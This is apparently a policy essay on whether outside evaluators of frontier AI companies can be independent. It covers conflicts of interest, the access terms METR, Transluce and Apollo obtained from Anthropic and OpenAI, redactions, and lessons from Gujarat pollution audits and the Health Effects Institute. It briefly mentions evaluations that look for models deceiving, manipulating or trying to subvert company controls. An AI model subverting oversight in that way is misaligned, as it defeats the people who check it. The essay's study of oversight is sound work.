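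The criticism about family ties is only partly right. AEF-1 covers shares held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Its specific prompts would miss Bak-Coleman's hypothetical evaluator, who gives his shares to his sister and then assesses the company. But AEF-1 is about as strict here as the US rules for federally funded health research. ETR, a health research organisation, wrote its *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* to comply with those rules, and the policy also covers only spouses, domestic partners and dependent children.

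Friendships may matter more than siblings in such a small field. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that by the same standard METR probably would too. METR deserves credit for the statement, but readers can't learn from it which staff have the ties or whether they worked on a given report.

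Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the assessor, but it doesn't bar that company's rivals from doing so. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman notes that nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The likely bias is also unusual, because a company partly owned by OpenAI's competitor has a reason to be too harsh on OpenAI, and OpenAI chose it anyway. I would worry more about what Goodfire might say about Anthropic.

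The AI Evaluator Forum had already narrowed this gap for evaluators who work inside companies. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), asks that no frontier AI company, including rivals of the one being evaluated, own or govern these evaluators. It also rules out other significant commercial business with these companies and any payment that depends on the findings. It would probably still allow a minority stake like Anthropic's. It would probably also allow employees' donations to Transluce, since a gift from an employee isn't commercial business with the employer. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have stricter rules for writing treatment guidelines. They treat a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant, and a panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it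 affects.

Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This matters even for METR, which has strict rules and names its supporters. They include Eric Schmidt's Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is backed by Jaan Tallinn. METR's rule excludes money from a junior Anthropic engineer with a few thousand shares but allows it from Schmidt and Tallinn, two of the company's earliest investors. A reader can find the connection by combining public sources, but the evaluator is better placed to state it. AEF-1 could ask evaluators to list the known AI holdings of any donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of their income.

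Evaluators' hope of future access to companies' models is the hardest problem, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot solve it. Others who want more outside evaluation also recognize the problem. Adan and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on researchers who depend on industry infrastructure to avoid findings that might jeopardize later access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states, "Evaluators depend on company goodwill". Every evaluator that works with unreleased models has this conflict, so disclosing it would not help readers choose between them. Disclosure can still reveal some of the conflict's consequences. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

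Together, the criticisms show that AEF-1 would let an evaluator with serious conflicts look independent, but not that any evaluation came out wrong. Bak-Coleman says he is more concerned with the structure, and whether the public can trust it, than with anyone's conduct. He seems right that the standard should borrow more from medicine. By his count, nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, although medical journals have worked on the same problem for decades.

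### What recusal and prohibition add

Recusal and prohibition remove the conflict, so readers don't have to work out how much to discount the work. The best evidence that prohibition changes behaviour comes from hospitals. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin et al., 2017) studied 19 American teaching hospitals that restricted visits and gifts from drug companies' sales representatives. It compared 2,126 doctors at these hospitals with about 24,600 similar doctors elsewhere. After the restrictions, the market share of promoted drugs, which had averaged about 19%, fell by 1.67 percentage points more among doctors at these hospitals than among the others.

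The effect is modest, around 9% of the promoted drugs' share, and the hospitals chose to adopt the rules, so they may have differed in other ways from hospitals that didn't. The study also covered doctors, not evaluators. But it has a comparison group, which the heart trials lacked, and it measured what doctors prescribed instead of what they said they would do.

For individuals, recusal should be the normal rule when money or a job is at stake. An evaluator who is discussing a job with a company should not help write the assessment of that company, even if the report discloses the talks. Recusal does little harm in such cases because a colleague can take over. Past employment is harder to handle because former employees often know where a company's problems are, and excluding everyone who had worked at a frontier AI company in the past four years would deprive evaluators of some of their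 best people. The heart associations' compromise would suit this case. A former employee could explain the company's systems to the team but not decide the report's conclusions.

Someone other than the person with the conflict has to apply the recusal rule. Dennis Blair judged his own conflict in the F-22 study and got it wrong. An evaluator could give these decisions to a board member with no ties to the companies it evaluates, and publish the number of recusals.

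Recusal cannot deal with a conflict that the whole organisation shares. Transluce can keep an employee with Anthropic shares away from an evaluation of Claude, but donations from Anthropic's employees also help pay the salaries of the team that replaces them. Only a limit on those donations would change that. METR bans them, so an evaluator can survive without them, at least if it is well known and has other donors. Under a ban, Transluce would have had to replace 38% of its revenue, and some of the most likely replacements are foundations whose donors also hold AI shares. A cap of perhaps 10% of revenue from any one company's employees would be easier to meet, and would still prevent any company's staff from closing Transluce by withdrawing their donations.

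Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also prohibits evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate. That removes the most obvious financial interest and should be easy to enforce, but it doesn't affect access, which Anthropic can presumably withdraw. Recusal can't remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back, and an evaluator that refused access to avoid the conflict would know much less about the models. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead proposes limiting the company's power, so that evaluators keep their access and their financial standing whatever they find.

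## Can outside reviewers be independent when the company controls access?

METR takes no payment from the AI companies it evaluates, but it can't study an unreleased model unless the company that built it agrees. A reviewer in this position can still publish conclusions the company dislikes, as METR did twice in 2026. But the company decides what the reviewer sees, and usually how much of the evidence anyone else sees.

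### What evaluators need besides money

An outside evaluator depends on the company for models, computing credits to run them, internal documents, conversations with staff and invitations to do further evaluations. METR says on its home page that companies have given it access and credits, which it uses for "evaluations, research, and engineering", so the credits support its general work as well as its assessments.

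Credits are the least worrying of these, because a foundation could pay for them instead. Only Anthropic can supply an unreleased Claude model or Anthropic's training records. An evaluator of Claude therefore has N = 1 for access under the formula for the effective number of funders, however many donors pay its staff. Oceanographers likewise depended on the Navy for its classified data on the ocean floor.

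Anthropic has said that its evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator with enough donors can be financially independent, but anyone who assesses Anthropic from the inside depends on it operationally, because they need access to its models and records.

### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later asked people not to call those tests audits, explaining that non-disclosure agreements covered all the work, that it had no right to report its findings outside the companies, and that nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. It never had the final version of GPT-4 and could not further train the versions it had.

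The terms had improved by October 2025. Anthropic had drafted a report arguing that its models posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that could lead to catastrophe. It showed METR the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR (2025) obtained further evidence before publishing a review. Both documents went through several revisions in the process.

In February and March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although they had that right with some earlier reports. But until it approved the use of its information, a company that disliked what METR was finding could have withdrawn without readers knowing, much as drug companies leave unwelcome trials unpublished.

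METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about why METR accepted this. METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that the need for these relationships affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgements. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

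This is documented sponsor influence without any payment. The influence seems to have been mild, since METR stands by its conclusions and any careful editor would cut a weak claim that didn't matter much. Evidence that METR had also cut equally weak claims that flattered the companies would be more reassuring.

AI companies came to need outside evaluators more after the Hugging Face breach. A reader commenting on the report concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which was probably true in the spring. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, publicly supported embedded evaluators, outside organisations that work inside an AI company to assess its models and practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. Anthropic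 also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The companies needed evaluators to keep these promises, and few organisations were qualified.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good argument for this kind of access. It points out that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company might already have used the model internally for some time, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Evaluators therefore need to see more, and earlier. But this also makes them more dependent on the company, because anyone can test a released model but only the company can open its internal records.

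### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators, which more than 100 people have signed. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as leaders and staff of evaluation organisations, who would benefit from the terms they were asking for. Besides its rules on ownership and payment, the letter has four conditions:

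- Companies should embed several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the board, and companies should redact only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security and intellectual property.
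- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits, and funding that will continue in such cases.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The condition on retaliation deals most directly with dependence. It covers lawsuits and funding in some detail but does not explicitly mention the easiest form of retaliation, which is not inviting the evaluator back. The condition on using several evaluators could make this easier. A company with four evaluators can drop the harshest one and still claim to have outside review, whereas dropping its only evaluator would be conspicuous.

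Apollo Research's principles put more weight on what evaluators can tell the public. Apollo says its standing norms rule out work that would misrepresent its results. In its agreement with OpenAI, it treated "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as essential. This requirement is less ambitious than the Forum's letter but easier to enforce, because an evaluator can refuse to start without it.

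OpenAI published its own list on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that its seven principles included time for the company to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense when attackers could exploit a weakness before the company repaired it, but it is harder to justify when the finding is about the company's conduct.

### What OpenAI agreed to

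OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) calls its role something like contract work.

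Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The six-week pilot starts in early December and covers OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

| Subject | Forum's letter, September | Transluce's terms with OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff doing similar work | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
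| Redaction | For a limited time and a few listed reasons | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Line to the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce can take concerns to a board committee, which also gets the unredacted findings |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None, but OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace |
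| Retaliation | Protection from lawsuits, and secure funding | No protection among the published terms |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems the most serious restriction, because one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators was that dangers can appear before a model's release. Transluce will be able to study at least one internal-only model but can't tell the public what it finds. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That gives the committee a check on OpenAI's executives, but the foundation owns about a quarter of the company, so it has a financial interest in the findings.

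Transluce staff also need OpenAI's approval to take part. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will handle company secrets. This power is narrower than the one DARPA wanted over JASON, because OpenAI can reject people but not choose their replacements. A company could still use it to keep out a known critic, so evaluators should publish how many people the company rejects.

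Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but an employee's warning may never reach the public if the company won't confirm it and Apollo can't find evidence of it in the documents. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited the report's conclusions. According to Apollo, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

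Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and no access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone the company hasn't approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

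The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Access to internal messages would make assessors more independent because they could find problems that nobody had thought, or wanted, to show them. An assessor who sees only selected tests and records can check the company's claims about them but is unlikely to notice a subject that the company left out.

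Still, the four organisations chose to accept these terms. Transluce chairs the Forum, which had published its minimum conditions only two months earlier. Together, the four probably had enough bargaining power to hold out for better terms, since OpenAI had made a public promise and could not easily have found four comparable replacements. Instead they accepted a limited pilot in the hope of more later. That may prove a sensible compromise, but the Forum's conditions will be harder to insist on now that several leading evaluators have worked without them.

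Transluce's hope of more access could also affect the pilot's findings. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its report while negotiating the next agreement. Epoch AI, by contrast, can at least look for another funder when its grant from Coefficient Giving runs out. OpenAI could largely remove this pressure by signing the 2027 agreement before it sees the report.

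### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much broader access at Anthropic. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave them free computing credits, which they used mostly to analyse data.

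Anthropic gave METR information that no outsider could have assembled from public sources. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes figures on each stage of training and the computing power it used, test scores for unreleased models, the company's own estimates of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about 15 interviews with staff.

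METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. It kept METR's main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

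Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how it trains models would help its competitors, and people who worry about the pace of AI have other reasons to keep those details from spreading. However, almost any good evidence about the speed of a company's research could help a competitor, so the company could use this reason to remove nearly all of it. The Forum's letter also allows redactions for intellectual property, and might well have allowed Anthropic's.

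The remaining evidence supports METR's conclusion only loosely. It relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

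Even less evidence is available on causes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report, so even Cotra has to take the attribution on trust. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow further progress.

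### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

Anthropic publishes its own risk reports, and METR has criticised two of them. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had too few people and poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

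The second disagreement was more important. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

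METR also read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In private, Anthropic put its central estimate of the acceleration just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two".

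The public wording was not false, and Anthropic had given METR the figures that showed its weakness. But "not yet" gives a misleading impression of safety when an estimate is this uncertain and this close to a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is the best example so far of what access can achieve, because a reviewer without the private version could not have known how much uncertainty the public one left out.

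It's unclear how much the review changed Anthropic's position. The company had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

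### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence. Giving an evaluator access shows only that the company was willing to do so. The evaluator's findings become evidence for other people when they can see what supports them. By that standard, METR's calculations from the Capabilities Index are evidence, while its claim that 80% of the acceleration is due to AI is closer to expert testimony.

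METR's testimony still has some value because METR has a reputation to lose, a record of disagreeing with Anthropic, and no fee at stake. But readers can't check its reasoning, and they couldn't tell if its relationship with the company had made it a little too generous. A partial solution would be for a second evaluator, one that doesn't depend on Anthropic for future work, to read the redacted evidence and publish whether it reaches the same conclusions. This would test METR's judgement without revealing the evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

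Dependence is more harmful because the science of evaluating AI is immature. Huo (2026) reported widespread questions about both the science and the evaluators' independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could check, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control.

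An accountant under pressure from a client can point to the accounting rules, but an AI evaluator has to rely on judgement. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back can favour the company without breaking any rule or even noticing. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 in METR's analysis shows how much room for judgement there can be. METR was right to publish that range, and registering the main method in advance, as drug trials do, would limit the room further.

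### How the evaluators do on the three tests

Evaluators have done least well on the first test, which is whether they study questions the company would not have chosen. METR studied a subject that Anthropic's policy already required the company to track. OpenAI and its assessors agreed on the subjects in advance, though METR can choose what to examine within its training run. Transluce has promised to report what further access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If it does, readers will see at least some of the questions that OpenAI did not want studied.

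METR passes the second test, with some qualifications. It published two reviews that criticised Anthropic's reports, and the second suggested that the company had understated how close it was to its own warning threshold. The headline finding is weaker evidence of independence, because Anthropic was about to list on the stock market and many investors would have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast as before. METR has also admitted leaving unflattering claims out of its four-company report. Even so, it has a stronger right to publish than RAND's Army center had with its study of Iraq planning.

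One encouraging sign on the third test is that Anthropic gave METR deeper access in August, three months after METR criticised the company's February report. But nothing suggests the criticism seriously displeased Anthropic, and both times METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low. No embedded evaluator has yet told a company that it should not use or release a valuable model.

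If that happened and the company withdrew its access, METR would probably survive, because it has other donors and can test publicly available models. In that respect it is safer than RAND was in 1962. But it could no longer do the work that requires a company's cooperation, and the company could invite another evaluator instead. Money from other donors can't prevent this. A clearinghouse that assigned and paid evaluators wouldn't prevent it either, unless companies had to admit whoever it sent.

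## Does it help if a third party chooses and pays the reviewer?

An intermediary between the payer and the researcher assigns the work, pays for it, or both. With a good intermediary, a reviewer's next job would not depend on pleasing the organisation under review. In the strongest direct test, an experiment with pollution auditors in India, this kind of arrangement cut false reports by about 80%, although the researchers changed several things at once. The arrangement would be harder to copy in AI, because there are few companies and they could decline to take part.

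### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat took the state government to court for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court required polluting plants to submit an outside audit, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

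The system had safeguards that would be respectable in an AI evaluator's policy today. Auditors had to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants still chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out. At those prices, some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

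Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative. They took all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit around Gujarat's two largest cities, put 233 of them at random into a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
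- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks received 52,500 rupees per plant, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

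Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

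Many audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that had not hired it than at plants that had. So the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This is the experiment's most important result for AI safety, where people often defend an evaluator by citing its staff's integrity.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The board threatened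 closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. Truthful reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where the board was likely to act on them.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecks, because every plant in the new system got all three. Auditors also earned nearly twice as much per plant as under the old system.

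Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If auditors earn more but nobody rechecks their work, they can keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. If colleges recheck the work but plants still choose their auditors, a lenient auditor will still attract customers. And an assigned auditor can't do the job properly for a fee that doesn't cover the measurements. This is plausible, and there is some weaker evidence about individual parts. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors in the old system also seem to have become more accurate after a surprise recheck at one of their plants.

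The experiment is limited evidence about AI for two reasons. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they did not test an industry-funded pool. The old system was also very bad, with auditors apparently making up readings. AI evaluators are more likely to make slightly generous judgements than to invent data, so an intermediary might improve their work by much less than 80%.

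### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but needed the High Court's permission and did not implement it until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a set fee. J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, also promised that someone would double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie found in 2019 that the board's officials were still only reading the reports and nobody was repeating measurements on site. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suspected that the board lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors had pressured it.

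No second experiment has tested how well the reform works without rechecks, but a later government audit is discouraging. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 review of air pollution in Gujarat, examined reports on 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19 and found that only one correctly calculated the unit's total pollution. The readings in the reports also didn't match those from the board's own inspections and continuous monitors, and the public could not see the reports. The Comptroller concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated". These findings don't prove that false reporting had returned, because pollution varies from day to day and many of these units were much larger than the factories in the experiment. Rechecks are meant to distinguish such innocent differences from false readings, but the board had not introduced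 them.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. One rule requires random assignment, but another lists audits assigned by the project's owner among an auditor's duties, and it isn't clear how the two fit together. The ministry left fees to later guidelines, so the rules don't address the conflict of interest that comes from how auditors are paid, as Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) noted. The rules do bar auditors from having family or financial ties to the plant they audit. Officials found it easier to regulate the adviser's other ties than its dependence on the client, as with Zuckert's policy for RAND and the rules for federal research centers.

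### Two sponsors who want different answers

The Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit that funds research on air pollution, has used an intermediary for much longer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers set it up in 1980, when neither trusted the other's research on the harm from exhaust fumes. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes its funding from the two sides as typically "balanced". The industry's contribution comes from 24 vehicle and engine companies, so no single manufacturer could close the institute by leaving.

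The sponsors can suggest subjects, but they do not choose the researchers or approve the findings. A research committee, made up mainly of university scientists, selects and oversees the studies. A review committee that has no part in this work then assesses the results, and the institute publishes the committee's commentary alongside the researchers' report. The second committee is needed because people who chose a study and oversaw it for years may be reluctant to find fault with it. The institute's board stands between the sponsors and both committees. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists no director with a current post at the EPA or a vehicle maker, although one chairs a motorists' association.

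The interests of the institute's two main funders often conflict, unlike those of many AI safety funders. Vehicle makers may lose money if a pollutant is found to be deadly, and an EPA regulation may be undermined if it is found to be harmless. If the institute leaned towards one sponsor, the other would have reason to complain and could withhold about half of the budget.

The balance is now less secure. In the year to June 2025, the EPA's grants for the institute's main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry again contributed about $5.3 million. The EPA still supplied more than half of total revenue because it also paid $5.1 million for separate research on energy. The one-year fall may be due mostly to the timing of grants. But if the gap in the main programme lasts, the institute will depend more on companies for its air pollution research, where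 it needs public trust.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences between residents. The Six Cities study helped justify the strict limits on fine particles that the EPA adopted in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the original data. Harvard refused to publish them because it had promised the participants confidentiality, and critics accused the EPA of relying on "secret science".

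Harvard then asked the Health Effects Institute to organise a reanalysis of its study and a similar one by the American Cancer Society. The institute picked an outside team led by Daniel Krewski, a Canadian statistician. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* describes two stages. The team first audited a sample of the original records and tried to reproduce the published numbers. It then tested whether the results held up under other reasonable methods, for example by allowing for other pollutants, climate and social conditions.

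The team published its report in 2000. It reproduced the 26% figure and found some errors, such as 14 deaths missing from the analysis, but none made an important difference. The second stage also largely confirmed the results, though pollution seemed to do less harm to better-educated people. Sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, which made it harder to attribute the whole effect to fine particles.

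This counts in the institute's favour on the second test, because half of its sponsors would have preferred a different answer. Those sponsors kept paying, so it has also done reasonably well on the third test. Another case came in 2022, when the institute published a study of 68.5 million older Americans that found a higher risk of death even where fine particles were below the US limit. The EPA was reviewing that limit at the time (RNRF's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects* covers the timing).

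Both sides accepted the answer only in part. After 2000 it was hard to argue that Harvard had miscalculated, but opponents of regulation could still object that the public couldn't see the data. Harvard Magazine's *Six Cities study air pollution revisited* (2018) reports that Scott Pruitt, who ran the EPA from 2017 to 2018, raised the complaint about secret science again. The EPA had once relied on the study, but by then its leader was hostile to it. The reanalysis also tested how only one of the two sponsors would respond to an unwelcome result. Its main finding suited the EPA of 2000, so nobody found out whether the agency would have accepted a report that the Six Cities study was wrong.

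### The clearinghouse proposal

On 28 September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, published *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. The paper criticises AI companies for either testing their own systems or choosing the outsiders who do. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly.

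| Part of the proposal | Closest evidence | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Gujarat certified its auditors before the experiment, and many still filed false reports | Weak on its own |
| Industry fees | Vehicle makers have helped pay for unwelcome research through the Health Effects Institute | Moderate, but the EPA paid about half |
| Neutral assignment | Gujarat's experiment | Strong in combination with set pay and rechecks, unknown alone |
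| Government oversight | Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut pollution when the board was likely to punish them | Moderate, if officials act on the reports |

Assignment is the most valuable part because it changes who decides whether an auditor gets more work. Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors but does not change what competent ones gain by pleasing a client. Garcia and Siegel Singh cite the financial auditing of public companies as one of their models. An independent board with government oversight accredits those auditors, but the companies still choose and pay them, which is the arrangement the clearinghouse is meant to end.

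The four main recommendations do not mention rechecks, though oversight of auditing firms could include them. Rechecks should be explicit from the start. Gujarat's board promised them but then introduced only the parts it could automate.

Other proposals would keep less of what worked in Gujarat. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government would set safety standards and licensed organisations would compete to verify that AI systems meet them. If companies could choose their verifier, lenient verifiers would have an advantage, as lenient auditors did under Gujarat's old system. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund, run by an independent non-profit, with rules on who qualifies as an assessor. No assessor would then take money directly from the company it assessed. The fund would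 do less to secure access for assessors if each company could still decide which qualified assessors to let in.

### How AI differs from pollution

A clearinghouse for frontier AI might have only five or six paying companies, and it would then depend on them much as evaluators do now. If five companies paid equal fees, losing one would cut the clearinghouse's income by a fifth. If fees rose with revenue, the largest company might supply much more than that. In Gujarat, the system did not need any particular plant's fee, and an auditor who lost one plant could audit others. A clearinghouse could reduce its risk by collecting several years' fees in advance, or by having a second sponsor with different interests, as the Health Effects Institute does.

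The fees need not be very large. METR's assessment of Anthropic this autumn took about half a person-year of work. Even a much more thorough audit would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

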